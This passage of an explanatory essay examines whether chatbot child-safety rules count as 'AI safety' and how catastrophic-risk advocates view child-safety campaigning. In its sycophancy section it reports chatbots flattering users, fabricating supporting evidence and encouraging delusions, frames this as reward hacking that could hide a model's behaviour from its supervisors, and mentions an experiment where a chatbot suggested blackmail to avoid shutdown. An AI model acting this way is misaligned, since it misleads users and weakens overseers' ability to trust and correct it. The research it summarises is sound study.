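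There is a stronger case that opponents tried to contain the details of child-safety rules than that they tried to avoid having rules at all. OpenAI opposed AB 1064, praised a weaker law and drafted a ballot measure close to the status quo before it accepted anything stricter. This suggests that the company was trying to limit the burden of child-safety laws, but does not by itself suggest that it was using children to distract from catastrophic AI risks.

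OpenAI's support in April 2026 for an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm is more relevant to that suspicion. OpenAI's representative warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a national framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Within a few months, the company supported both new duties towards teenagers and less liability for disasters. That is compatible with a deliberate trade, but OpenAI would have wanted to limit its liability for disasters whether or not anyone was regulating chatbots.

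Politicians' motives are easier to infer. Cruz offered Blackburn exceptions because he needed her support, and the administration added its carve-out after the draft order leaked, then proposed a narrower one three months later. Some surely also cared about children. Trump had signed the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes in 2025, when no preemption deal depended on it. But the law mainly restricts what people and platforms do with sexual images, and requires very little of the companies that build frontier models.

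## Should protecting children count as AI safety?

Whether rules on chatbots and children belong under "AI safety" is a separate question from why OpenAI backed them. Almost any definition that is not limited to catastrophe would include a teenager's suicide. Loneliness and dependence on a chatbot are harder to classify, and academics who have written about the term give different reasons for including them.

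### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the way words about harm gradually come to cover more. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant a child repeatedly and deliberately picking on someone weaker. The word later came to include milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight, and behaviour in new settings, such as offices and the internet.

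Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has broadened in AI. They start from safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health includes physical harm and severe psychological injury, such as trauma. They say "safety" has expanded to include milder harms, such as those to emotional wellbeing, and other kinds of harm, such as social injustice from biased hiring software and human extinction.

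Yudkowsky accused other people of stretching the term "AI safety", but this last claim implies that, by the standards of safety engineering, his own side had stretched it too. The senators who compared chatbots to unsafe toys were closer to the engineers' meaning than he was.

A different baseline would give a different result. The people who popularised "AI safety" around 2015 were already worried about extinction, so the phrase did not acquire that meaning later. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, not just an earlier period with a later one. Calling extinction a new kind of harm is also odd, since it would consist of many deaths. They answer that existential risk includes humanity losing control of its future, which is further from anything engineers used to assess. Their collection of papers and official documents shows that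 some people use "safety" broadly, but not how common this is.

Only some chatbot harms are serious enough to meet the engineers' threshold for safety. Suicide clearly is, and so are severe delusions, though an engineer would still ask whether the chatbot contributed and whether the risk was acceptable, given the likelihood and severity of the harm. Loneliness, low mood and dependence mostly fall below the threshold. Fearnley and Habli suggest that concern for vulnerable users is lowering it, because something mild for most people can be serious for a person in crisis. Toy standards offer a precedent, since they already make special allowance for children.

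Dependence might also count without any change to the definition. Safety engineers study how a cluttered cockpit display overloads a pilot, because an overloaded pilot may crash. Similarly, a teenager's dependence on a chatbot could be a safety problem because it makes a death more likely, for example if the teenager stops confiding in anyone else. By that reasoning, New York's ban on chatbots flattering minors is a safety rule only to the extent that flattery leads to something worse. If an adult felt lonelier after a month with a companion app but was otherwise well, that loneliness would still fall outside the definition.

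Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall. They hope that, among other benefits, people will have to specify which harms they mean once "safety" can mean so many things. That seems optimistic, given how many pollsters asked about "safety standards" without naming a danger. Fearnley and Habli also warn that the word will be useless in practice if everything is a safety issue.

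### The case for counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose what they consider the most useful definition of "AI safety". Under this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. The definition sets no minimum severity, so research on dependence qualifies, as does research on suicide or extinction.

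Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety excludes work whose main aim is justice for people already harmed, and work on helping people flourish. Under this definition, training a chatbot not to encourage suicide would count as AI safety, but building a better maths tutor would not. Compensating the Raines would count only insofar as the prospect of paying makes companies more careful.

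They judge a definition by whether it explains why the research that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and whether using it would lead to less harm.

They argue that a definition limited to catastrophe would split the field's technical work arbitrarily, because most of it consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Research on how a model works internally can help against many kinds of harm. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training data contained both. They also reject treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would leave out theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

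They compare a field that ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent with one that considers only catastrophe. The restricted field would pass over some good projects, ignore some useful experts, and neglect work on existing systems, whose results are easier to check. Companies could also talk about the dangers of future models while resisting rules on the ones they already sell.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that research on catastrophe would lose out. They argue that it would lose only its automatic priority. A field that judges projects on their merits would still put this research first if it prevented more harm than any other work, though they suspect that it doesn't.

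This comparison is unfair because a field that always chooses the most useful projects will outperform any other. Real funders cannot calculate how much harm a project will prevent, especially when that harm has never happened, so they may favour whatever is easiest to document. Whether a wider meaning of "AI safety" would draw attention away from catastrophe is a question of fact that no definition can settle.

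The argument also doesn't allow for a division of labour. Cancer researchers do not make medicine worse by leaving heart disease to others. Similarly, a field's narrow focus on preventing catastrophe would do no harm if other people were working on the risks chatbots pose to teenagers and the two groups had little to learn from each other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are more persuasive when they argue that the groups have a lot to learn from each other.

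Researchers do not currently behave as if the Safety Conception were true. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They found that 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harm that affects society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Some of this gap comes from the models' instructions, which put misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk under "safety", and harm to people and groups under "ethics". Silva and Oduro chose this narrow definition of safety to criticise it, and argue that it determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias.

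The Safety Conception is a good definition for a research field because it lets researchers follow a problem in any direction, but it is too broad for a law or a poll. SB 53 has to define a catastrophe by a specific number of deaths so that companies know when to file a report. In a poll, support for "AI safety" in the widest sense doesn't show what voters want done first.

### A problem that researchers may not legally test

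If the groups have much to learn from each other, the same methods should work for both. AI-generated sexual images of children are a difficult test of this. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue that standard safety methods assume researchers can view, produce and share harmful material. Doing any of these things with child sexual abuse material is illegal for almost everyone.

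Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release, is harder to do legally for child abuse images than for malware. Testers may legally ask a model to write malware, and leading laboratories build collections of malware to train their defences. But a tester in the United States who deliberately gets a model to produce a child abuse image is committing a crime, so developers test the model on something similar but legal, or skip the test.

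Removing abuse images from the training data may not be enough, because models can combine things they have learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and, separately, on pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blond people wearing glasses without having seen any examples. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography might combine those too. Because the experiment used glasses as a legal stand-in, it shows how the problem could arise but not how well any particular model would produce abuse images.

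Offenders also download open-weight models, which anyone can copy and modify, and retrain them on abuse images. Researchers have designed models that stop working properly when someone retrains them for a forbidden purpose, but building this defence often requires training on the forbidden material.

Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems of this kind. They consider the objection that child safety needs no new methods, only more consistent use of existing ones, and grant that the core technical challenges are not unique to it. The legal obstacles are specific to child abuse material, but Kale and colleagues expect some solutions to be useful in less regulated areas. For example, a way to stop people from retraining a model to produce child abuse images might also suggest how to stop them from retraining one to help with bioweapons.

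None of this would have helped Adam Raine, because *Position* is about images and leaves chatbots to future work. The conference's page nevertheless gives the paper a broader title about "child safety".

### Why so few papers on mental health?

The law does not stop researchers in the same way from studying how chatbots affect users' minds, yet few papers at the main technical conferences are about this. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found only 10 papers on threats to mental health or thinking skills among about 18,000 in the 2025 proceedings of leading AI conferences, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety. In technical documents published between 2022 and 2025 about seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, companies regularly discussed hate speech, cyberattacks and weapons, but rarely addiction or the loss of skills.

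Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several explanations, which they admit rely heavily on their own perception. The most convincing are about measurement and money. Anyone can recognise a slur or a violent image in a single output, whereas dependence develops over many conversations that may each look harmless. A company that encourages people to log off also loses traffic. Free chatbots already shut users out for hours when they reach a usage limit, but companies set these limits for financial reasons. Chalkidis and Søgaard want limits based on users' wellbeing, at least for the most vulnerable, much as Adam's Law now limits minors' time.

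The count is probably too low. The search looked for keywords in titles and abstracts, so it could easily have missed a paper on flattery that did not mention mental health. The company documents also predate the strictest chatbot laws.

The evidence of harm is also limited. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with real people, but loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more. "AI addiction" is not yet a formal diagnosis, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most studies of it survey people only once and rely on what they report about themselves.

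### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the clearest technical problem that child safety and catastrophic risk have in common. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate or compare answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people will like, and the chatbot learns to give answers that this model scores highly. People often like to hear that they are right, so the chatbot learns to agree with them.

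*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, classifies sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues gave another example in 2016, an imagined cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), alignment researchers were writing about sycophancy in language models in 2022, before Garcia sued Character.AI. People who worry about losing control of AI have reason to care about sycophancy, because a very capable system that tells its supervisors what they want to hear would be hard to supervise.

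Ordinary adults are susceptible too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

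In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again, so companies have little commercial reason to fix the problem. In another experiment, whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference, which casts doubt on laws that rely on reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

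Sycophancy may also help explain the delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

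To see whether this could happen to a perfectly rational person, Chandra and colleagues simulated one. The simulated user begins undecided about a question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the conversation proceeds in rounds:

1. The user expresses an opinion, choosing each side as often as their current confidence in it suggests.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.
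3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion that the user has just expressed, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The user became 99 percent sure of the false answer half the time with a completely sycophantic chatbot, but almost never with an impartial one. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies misled users significantly more often than an impartial one.

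Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still select true facts that suited the user. Warning users about sycophancy helped only partly. The simulation shows that users need not be vulnerable to develop a delusion. But it cannot show how often this happens to real people, because they can also ask a friend.

A simple pass/fail test can miss sycophancy, because a chatbot can decline to endorse a bad plan and still flatter the person who proposed it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found that nearly 19 percent of responses passed but still scored high for sycophancy.

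Reducing sycophancy would not remove every risk that chatbots pose to children. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional bonds, treats attachment as a separate problem. A model can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging attachment, and it can encourage attachment the user did not seek without agreeing with anything the user says. And some remedies for sycophancy would not reduce catastrophic risk. A filter that blocks sycophantic replies might protect teenagers, but it would not make a more capable model honest with the people supervising it. Changing how companies reward models in training is more likely to help with both child safety and catastrophic risk.

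## Why do some advocates call child safety a distraction?

Even if some technical work serves both causes, a campaigner who gets half an hour with a senator still has to choose what to talk about. Some catastrophic-risk advocates, meaning people who work on AI policy mainly because of catastrophic risk, think it is a mistake to use that time on present harms. Few of them mention children. They write about "current issues" or popular movements in general, so applying their arguments to a law like SB 243 takes some inference. The exception is a commenter who attacked child-safety activism by name, but on the ground that it does harm, which is a separate objection from distraction.

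### Superintelligence or a better chatbot?

In early 2026 PauseAI UK, which wants to pause the development of frontier models, was planning a London protest with Pull the Plug, a new organisation concerned mainly with present harms. PauseAI UK's director announced the protest in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (2026) and wrote that the vast majority of people in AI safety supported such coalitions in theory but in practice had misgivings about allies who did not emphasise extinction.

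One person who replied thought that talking about present harms unrelated to the control problem was more likely to distract people than to help. The main problem, in this commenter's view, is that most people do not understand that companies are trying to build AI more capable than any human, that these companies hope it will help design its own successors, and that nobody has a reliable way to control it. Audiences tend to imagine a more competent chatbot instead.

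The commenter would have felt differently if some politically feasible policy would make a big difference and needed only more supporters. But the policies that seemed useful were drastic, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight GPUs (the chips that most AI runs on) or negotiating an international pause with China. Politicians would agree to those only if they had a fairly accurate picture of the danger.

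This argument has some merit, because many Americans already think of chatbots when they hear "AI", and another story about a teenager and ChatGPT will not make them think of a system that can outwit governments. But it depends on the belief that modest laws are nearly useless. A legislator can vote for a modest law such as SB 53 without expecting superintelligence. Some present harms are also connected to the control problem. ChatGPT's sycophancy, for example, was a small failure by OpenAI to control what it trains, and a campaigner could use it to explain the larger problem.

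Someone else in the same discussion feared that "conflationary alliances" would backfire. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* uses the term for alliances that recruit people by getting them to treat different value-laden ideas, such as "technical safety" and "existential safety", as the same. A campaign for "AI safety" could easily become one. Parents and people worried about extinction could demand it together and find out only when someone drafts the bill that they want different things. Wang had thought the same vagueness helped people cooperate.

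### Is there only so much attention?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that the AI safety community has plenty of money, talent and attention but keeps diverting them to projects that avoid telling people about the risk of extinction. His examples include technical research, tests of models, and awareness campaigns that leave extinction out. A campaign about chatbots and teenagers would fit the last description if it never mentioned extinction.

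Ethics researchers had earlier called extinction risk a distraction, and people worried about extinction had a good answer. Nobody says that concern about incompetent police distracts from concern about corrupt police. Newspapers don't limit themselves to a fixed number of police stories, so a popular story about one failing tends to bring more coverage of the other. One writer suspected that the quarrel was really about status, because each camp feared that success for the other's issue would make the other camp look right about everything.

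Stories about Adam Raine may also have made editors more interested in OpenAI's other problems. Status explains less of the disagreement this time, because child-safety groups and catastrophic-risk advocates were often on the same side. Common Sense Media (2025) says that in May 2025 it and three other groups led a coalition of 77 organisations against the moratorium on state AI laws. One of the three was Encode, a youth group that also campaigns on frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation later joined Common Sense Media and Encode in a letter asking senators to delete the moratorium "to protect our families".

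The police comparison is weaker for legislatures and small organisations. Legislative sessions have limited time, and a lobbyist who spends an afternoon on age checks has less time for SB 53. Even the writer who blamed status granted that people face real trade-offs in how they spend their time and money.

So far, the legislatures of California and New York have addressed both child safety and the safety of the most advanced models. An opinion piece in The Hill against the moratorium cited New York's safeguards for AI companions and for the most advanced models in the same sentence. Child-safety groups also declined at least one chance to protect only their own laws. Common Sense Media urged senators to reject the Blackburn–Cruz compromise despite its exception for children, complaining that it had been written "without our input". Danny Weiss of the same organisation told Transformer that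 concern about children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", where people had been talking about beating China.

There are many more child-safety bills than frontier bills. In January 2026, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that states had seen dozens of child-safety bills in 2025 and would probably see well over a hundred in 2026. But many legislators who sponsor a chatbot bill would never have sponsored one on frontier models. Better evidence that child-safety bills are crowding out frontier bills would be a frontier bill that died because its sponsor or committee had turned to children instead, and Alfour does not name one.

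### An astronomer with opinions on zoning

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) is about unrelated politics, although its title sounds like an attack on child-safety campaigning. It gives the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. If the astronomer testified to Congress about the asteroid and, between appearances, posted prolifically about zoning reform, people would reasonably wonder how real the threat was.

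The author thinks that leading figures in AI safety do themselves the same damage by commenting on housing, immigration or the Middle East, and calls this "hobby politics". The author wants organisations to stay nonpartisan, public figures to keep their views on unrelated causes private, and the movement to look for champions in both parties. Climate campaigners, in the author's view, lacked this discipline and so helped their opponents portray climate change as part of a left-wing package.

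One reader cited the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman as a counterexample, because he posts about many subjects and still plainly believes that climate change threatens everyone. The author replied that Stallman was a poor communicator who had repeatedly hurt his own causes.

The hobbies the author lists do not include child safety. In the comments, the author did contrast the danger of extinction with "mundane harms" such as deepfakes, but also called deepfakes nasty and said that focusing on mundane harms was not necessarily bad.

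The argument applies only partly to child safety. A senator might wonder why someone who expects human extinction is working on whether chatbots may flatter 16-year-olds. But the author mainly worries that AI safety will become a partisan issue, and few AI issues are less partisan than child safety. The author suggests several Republicans as possible allies, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, who have both campaigned on child safety for years.

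### Who would take over a mass movement?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries about a different loss of focus. He published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) about two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction for general readers. Leicht saw the book and PauseAI's protests as part of a well-funded push to build a popular movement for AI safety, and he expected the movement's founders to lose control of it soon.

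He begins by arguing that loss of control is too complicated an issue to attract enough people for a movement, so organisers would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. These recruits would need simple, lasting demands, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, its demand would have been unworkable by 2025.

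Members would also have trouble seeing whether they were making progress. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expected members to return to their original grievances, until the movement became "an everything bagel of populist commitments". Politicians could then satisfy it with rules that did little to prevent catastrophe.

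He also feared that organisers would discredit existing support. In his account, senators struck down the moratorium because they believed the popular opposition to it was genuine. If funders had spent the previous year building a movement, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as manufactured. He thought the public would also judge everyone in AI safety, including moderate experts, by the most embarrassing protesters.

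Leicht does not include child safety among the causes that might take over, but it would be a strong candidate. Parents' groups have demands that any legislator can understand and victories that members can see, both of which he says AI safety lacks. Many parents could regard Adam's Law as a win and stop campaigning.

Leicht's recommendation, however, is quite close to child-safety campaigning. He wants narrow groups that can credibly speak for a particular constituency, and he cites Encode as an example to follow because it paired its youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Such a group cannot drift from its purpose as easily, because it never promised to represent everyone who dislikes AI. Leicht objects to a mass movement in the name of AI safety, although in a separate essay, *AI & Child Safety*, he also warns that narrow rules for children could use up the political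 momentum.

Encode's record gives his advice some support, because the small organisation has worked on both kinds of law. In introducing a podcast interview with Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours credits the group with helping to pass AI safety laws in California and New York, defeat federal preemption and criminalise the sharing of deepfake pornography. The introduction is friendly to its guest, and it is hard to know how much Encode contributed to each result.

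Campaigns about children have nonetheless faced the attack that Leicht predicted for a mass movement. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* accuses "leftist activists" linked to effective altruism of using children to "smuggle" AI regulation into Republican states, with the help of commissioned polls, hired local Republicans and "dark money". The article is fiercely partisan and poor evidence for the charge, but it shows that groups with a narrow cause can still face it.

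A company might also use a child-safety campaign to serve its own interests. In March 2026, the privacy group EPIC joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure it had negotiated with Common Sense Media. EPIC (2026) said the measure would protect OpenAI rather than children and set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them.

The rest of Leicht's theory is hard to test because there has not been much of a mass movement. About 300 people attended the joint London protest at its peak, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. The alliance with Pull the Plug may have increased turnout, but 300 is too few to show whose demands would prevail in a large movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that some opponents of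 AI celebrated, suggests the greater mistake was raising the alarm before building a broad coalition.

### Telling lawmakers outright

Alfour thinks campaigners do not need to begin with a gentler issue. He says that policy experts used to warn ControlAI that politicians were not ready to hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and that some recommended "current issues" instead. ControlAI had campaigned on deepfakes, among other things, before it switched to its "Direct Institutional Plan", in which staff email and meet lawmakers to tell them that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Alfour considers persuasion the easiest step, because lawmakers already want everyone to stay alive and most had not heard the case.

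Alfour reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign. He also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026 on extinction risk and a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

These figures refute the claim that politicians would not listen at all, but they are weaker evidence that the direct approach works better than others. A critic who replied to Alfour's post on LessWrong, a forum used by many people worried about extinction, counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The statement they supported was also fairly cautious. It reported that scientists and chief executives had called the risk of extinction a global priority, said that superintelligent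 systems "would compromise national and global security", and asked the government to keep an existing promise of binding regulation.

For comparison, the critic pointed to a parliamentary motion of February 3, 2026, about chatbots and children. It expressed concern about self-harm, sexual content and chatbots that pose as therapists, and called for restrictions based on the risk of mental harm. Thirty-three MPs had signed it, and the critic concluded that getting 35 MPs to sign something against AI is not very hard.

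But the same comparison can also support Alfour's argument, because about as many MPs signed up over extinction as over children. The comparison is uneven, since ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers for over a year and the motion was recent, but it is still evidence against the assumption that politicians will sign up only for the more familiar issue.

Signing takes little effort in either case. The critic looked up five of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or remarks on deepfakes, the chatbot Grok's sexualised images of women, and data centres' effect on the climate. Another commenter doubted that Alfour could skip persuasion for long, arguing that attention and information may be enough to win support for a vague statement, but politicians must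 accept the worldview behind a law before they will stop companies from making a lot of money. Alfour conceded that the statements had not yet led to laws.

The public may be harder to reach with warnings about extinction than lawmakers in a private meeting. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Campaigners talked more about extinction during that time, but the fall does not show that their message failed, because concern might have fallen further without it.

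Alfour also told his critics that people who work in AI policy and believe in extinction risk are being dishonest if they do not make that belief abundantly clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar charge against ControlAI's old deepfakes campaign. He called it misleading, said it relied on cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that ControlAI cared less about deepfakes than about slowing AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

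A child safety campaign would be open to the same suspicion if its organisers privately thought the harm to children was minor. Someone who is appalled by what happened to Adam Raine and also fears human extinction could run one honestly, as long as they admitted to both concerns.

### Is child-safety activism itself harmful?

After the Senate struck down the moratorium, a LessWrong post encouraged people worried about catastrophic risk to consider working for the organisations that had fought it, including two children's groups, Common Sense Media and Fairplay. One commenter objected to focusing on children's safety, arguing that the vast majority of activism for it did a great deal of harm and that the activists had been right about the moratorium only by chance. The commenter thought the other groups listed in the post looked promising.

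The comment gives no examples, but critics of online-safety laws have given many. The technology researcher danah boyd argues in *KOSA isn’t designed to help kids* that bills like the Kids Online Safety Act use children to advance an anti-technology agenda and will hurt the most vulnerable young people. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s KOSA Endorsement Is Regulatory Capture With A Smiley Face* (2026) accuses Blackburn of wanting to censor LGBTQ speech and Blumenthal of wanting to end encryption. It adds that OpenAI supports the bill so that Congress will burden social media companies instead of AI companies. These claims about motives are hostile guesses, but a law can restrict what gay teenagers read or weaken everyone's privacy even if its sponsors don't intend it to.

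Both of those articles are about social media. On chatbots, the Uehiro Oxford Institute warns that age limits imposed without clear evidence may signal concern rather than prevent harm. It would rather teach young people about AI and examine the design features that encourage them to confide in a chatbot.

The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* argues that a ban would cut children off from products that are getting safer. On KORA, a test of child safety, GPT-4o scored 37 percent and a ChatGPT model from March 2026 scored 71 percent. But this improvement came while parents were suing OpenAI and legislators were threatening new laws, so activists may deserve some of the credit.

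The commenter's "vast majority" claim remains unsupported, and the amount of harm depends on the rule. The GUARD Act's age checks would burden every adult who uses a companion chatbot, whereas SB 243's crisis protocol places almost no burden on users. Someone who accepts the critics' case against age checks can still support the protocol, and a catastrophic-risk advocate who joins a child-safety coalition should probably find out which of the two it wants.

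Another participant in the thread thought that these activists were among the few people who had ever got companies to enforce limits on what AI can do, and that catastrophic-risk advocates could learn from them. The participant gave the example of Google's Gemini 2.5, which by default blocked more when it generated images than when it generated text, and attributed the difference to people who worry about children. That is a guess about Google's reasons, but the law on child abuse images makes it plausible.

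## Why do other advocates campaign on child safety?

Catastrophic-risk advocates who campaign on child safety do so mostly to gain political influence. Well-known experts take the risk of extinction seriously, but few people vote on it. Parents are already organised, and senators of both parties have listened to two of them, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine. Some advocates therefore want to ally with parents, though most of these also want to ally with people worried about jobs or data centres.

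### Side roads

John Sherman worked in television and video production for decades and, by his own account, knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone on Earth would die. He now runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to people outside the field. Extinction is still his main concern, but he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and that people in AI safety who refuse to do so are stuck.

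Transformer illustrates the idea with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about his office's new AI policies, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. One child uses ChatGPT, nobody knows what for, and another talks about leaving college to work in construction. Sherman would approach all of them. He wants advocates to "run full speed ahead towards people who are concerned about their kids" and towards people concerned about data centres.

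Sherman is an awkward spokesman for a gentler approach. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired him as director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. By then, clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. His remark was about the AI race, so it gives advocates little reason to avoid talking about children.

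Alex McCoy, a progressive organiser, argues that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join with constituencies that already have power. Organisers on the left usually centre campaigns on the people most affected, and McCoy supports this for the practical reason that he thinks those people fight hardest. He expects Congress to legislate on AI and thinks the organised groups that take part will decide what is in the law.

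McCoy also blames both catastrophic risk and everyday grievances on an unaccountable group of billionaire investors and executives, and describes problems with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as "symptoms". This argument may help build a coalition, but it is only partly true of extinction risk. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system, a well-regulated company or a government laboratory could lose control of one too. Someone who joined the coalition to limit billionaires' power might be satisfied with taxing them, which wouldn't solve the control problem.

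### What makes people act?

A technology founder new to the field argued in 2026 that campaigners should keep working on extinction risk but stop opening with it. The founder relied on a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

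The trial did not include harm to children as a category, so it supports the advice about extinction better than it supports campaigning on children. The founder expected harm to children to score much higher than harm to relationships in general, citing how many teenagers use AI companions and how many parents worry about them. But the same essay says that worry does not reliably lead to action, and gives job losses as an example. One suggestive detail is that more participants expressed anger about child safety in their written answers in the week when the scandal over Grok's sexualised images peaked.

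The founder's political theory is that lobbyists' money can weaken a technical rule nobody is watching, but politicians hesitate to repeal a rule that many parents care about because they could lose votes. The public would put pressure on politicians, and experts would write the rules. Parents who learn why nobody can make a companion chatbot reliably safe might also see why more powerful systems are a problem.

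A movement about harms that are already visible could also recruit people who reject the argument about extinction. One reader considered extinction risk massively overblown and would never join a movement about it, but would join one about visible harms.

### New Orleans and YouTube

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has built this kind of alliance. In March 2026 it announced a declaration on AI whose supporters ranged from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to progressives, labour unions and faith groups. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. The coalition had met in New Orleans to ratify the text.

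Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, began his list of AI companies' offences with systems that had "harmed children and ruined lives at a disturbing scale", according to the institute. He then listed lost jobs and concentrated power. This is consistent with his 2024 advice to name specific dangers.

The institute also pays for videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the institute has funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme in 2025, and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The separate Frame Fellowship trains experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60 percent of their content during that time to be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs with an audience that is about 70 percent women.

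Creators can reach far more people than the advocates can alone. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The group also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that got 1.8 million. Green remained unconvinced, saying he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

Little of this material seems to be about children. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is weak evidence against the result of the Social Change Lab's trial, because watching a frightening video takes much less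 effort than joining a campaign. But it suggests that extinction can attract an audience without being tied to another issue such as child safety.

### Humans First

McCoy got to test his argument at Humans First, a group meant to unite ordinary people on the left and right against the AI companies. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and the center lent it money to get started. McCoy led the left coalition and Amy Kremer led the right one. Kremer, a Tea Party organiser, had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

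Humans First launched in March and became a purely conservative organisation in April, with Kremer as its chair. McCoy helped set up a separate group for the left but then departed, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Kremer explained the split by saying that organisers need their own side's trust, and that her people and McCoy's disagreed about Donald Trump. Joe Allen, the conservative writer who had come up with the idea, left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan.

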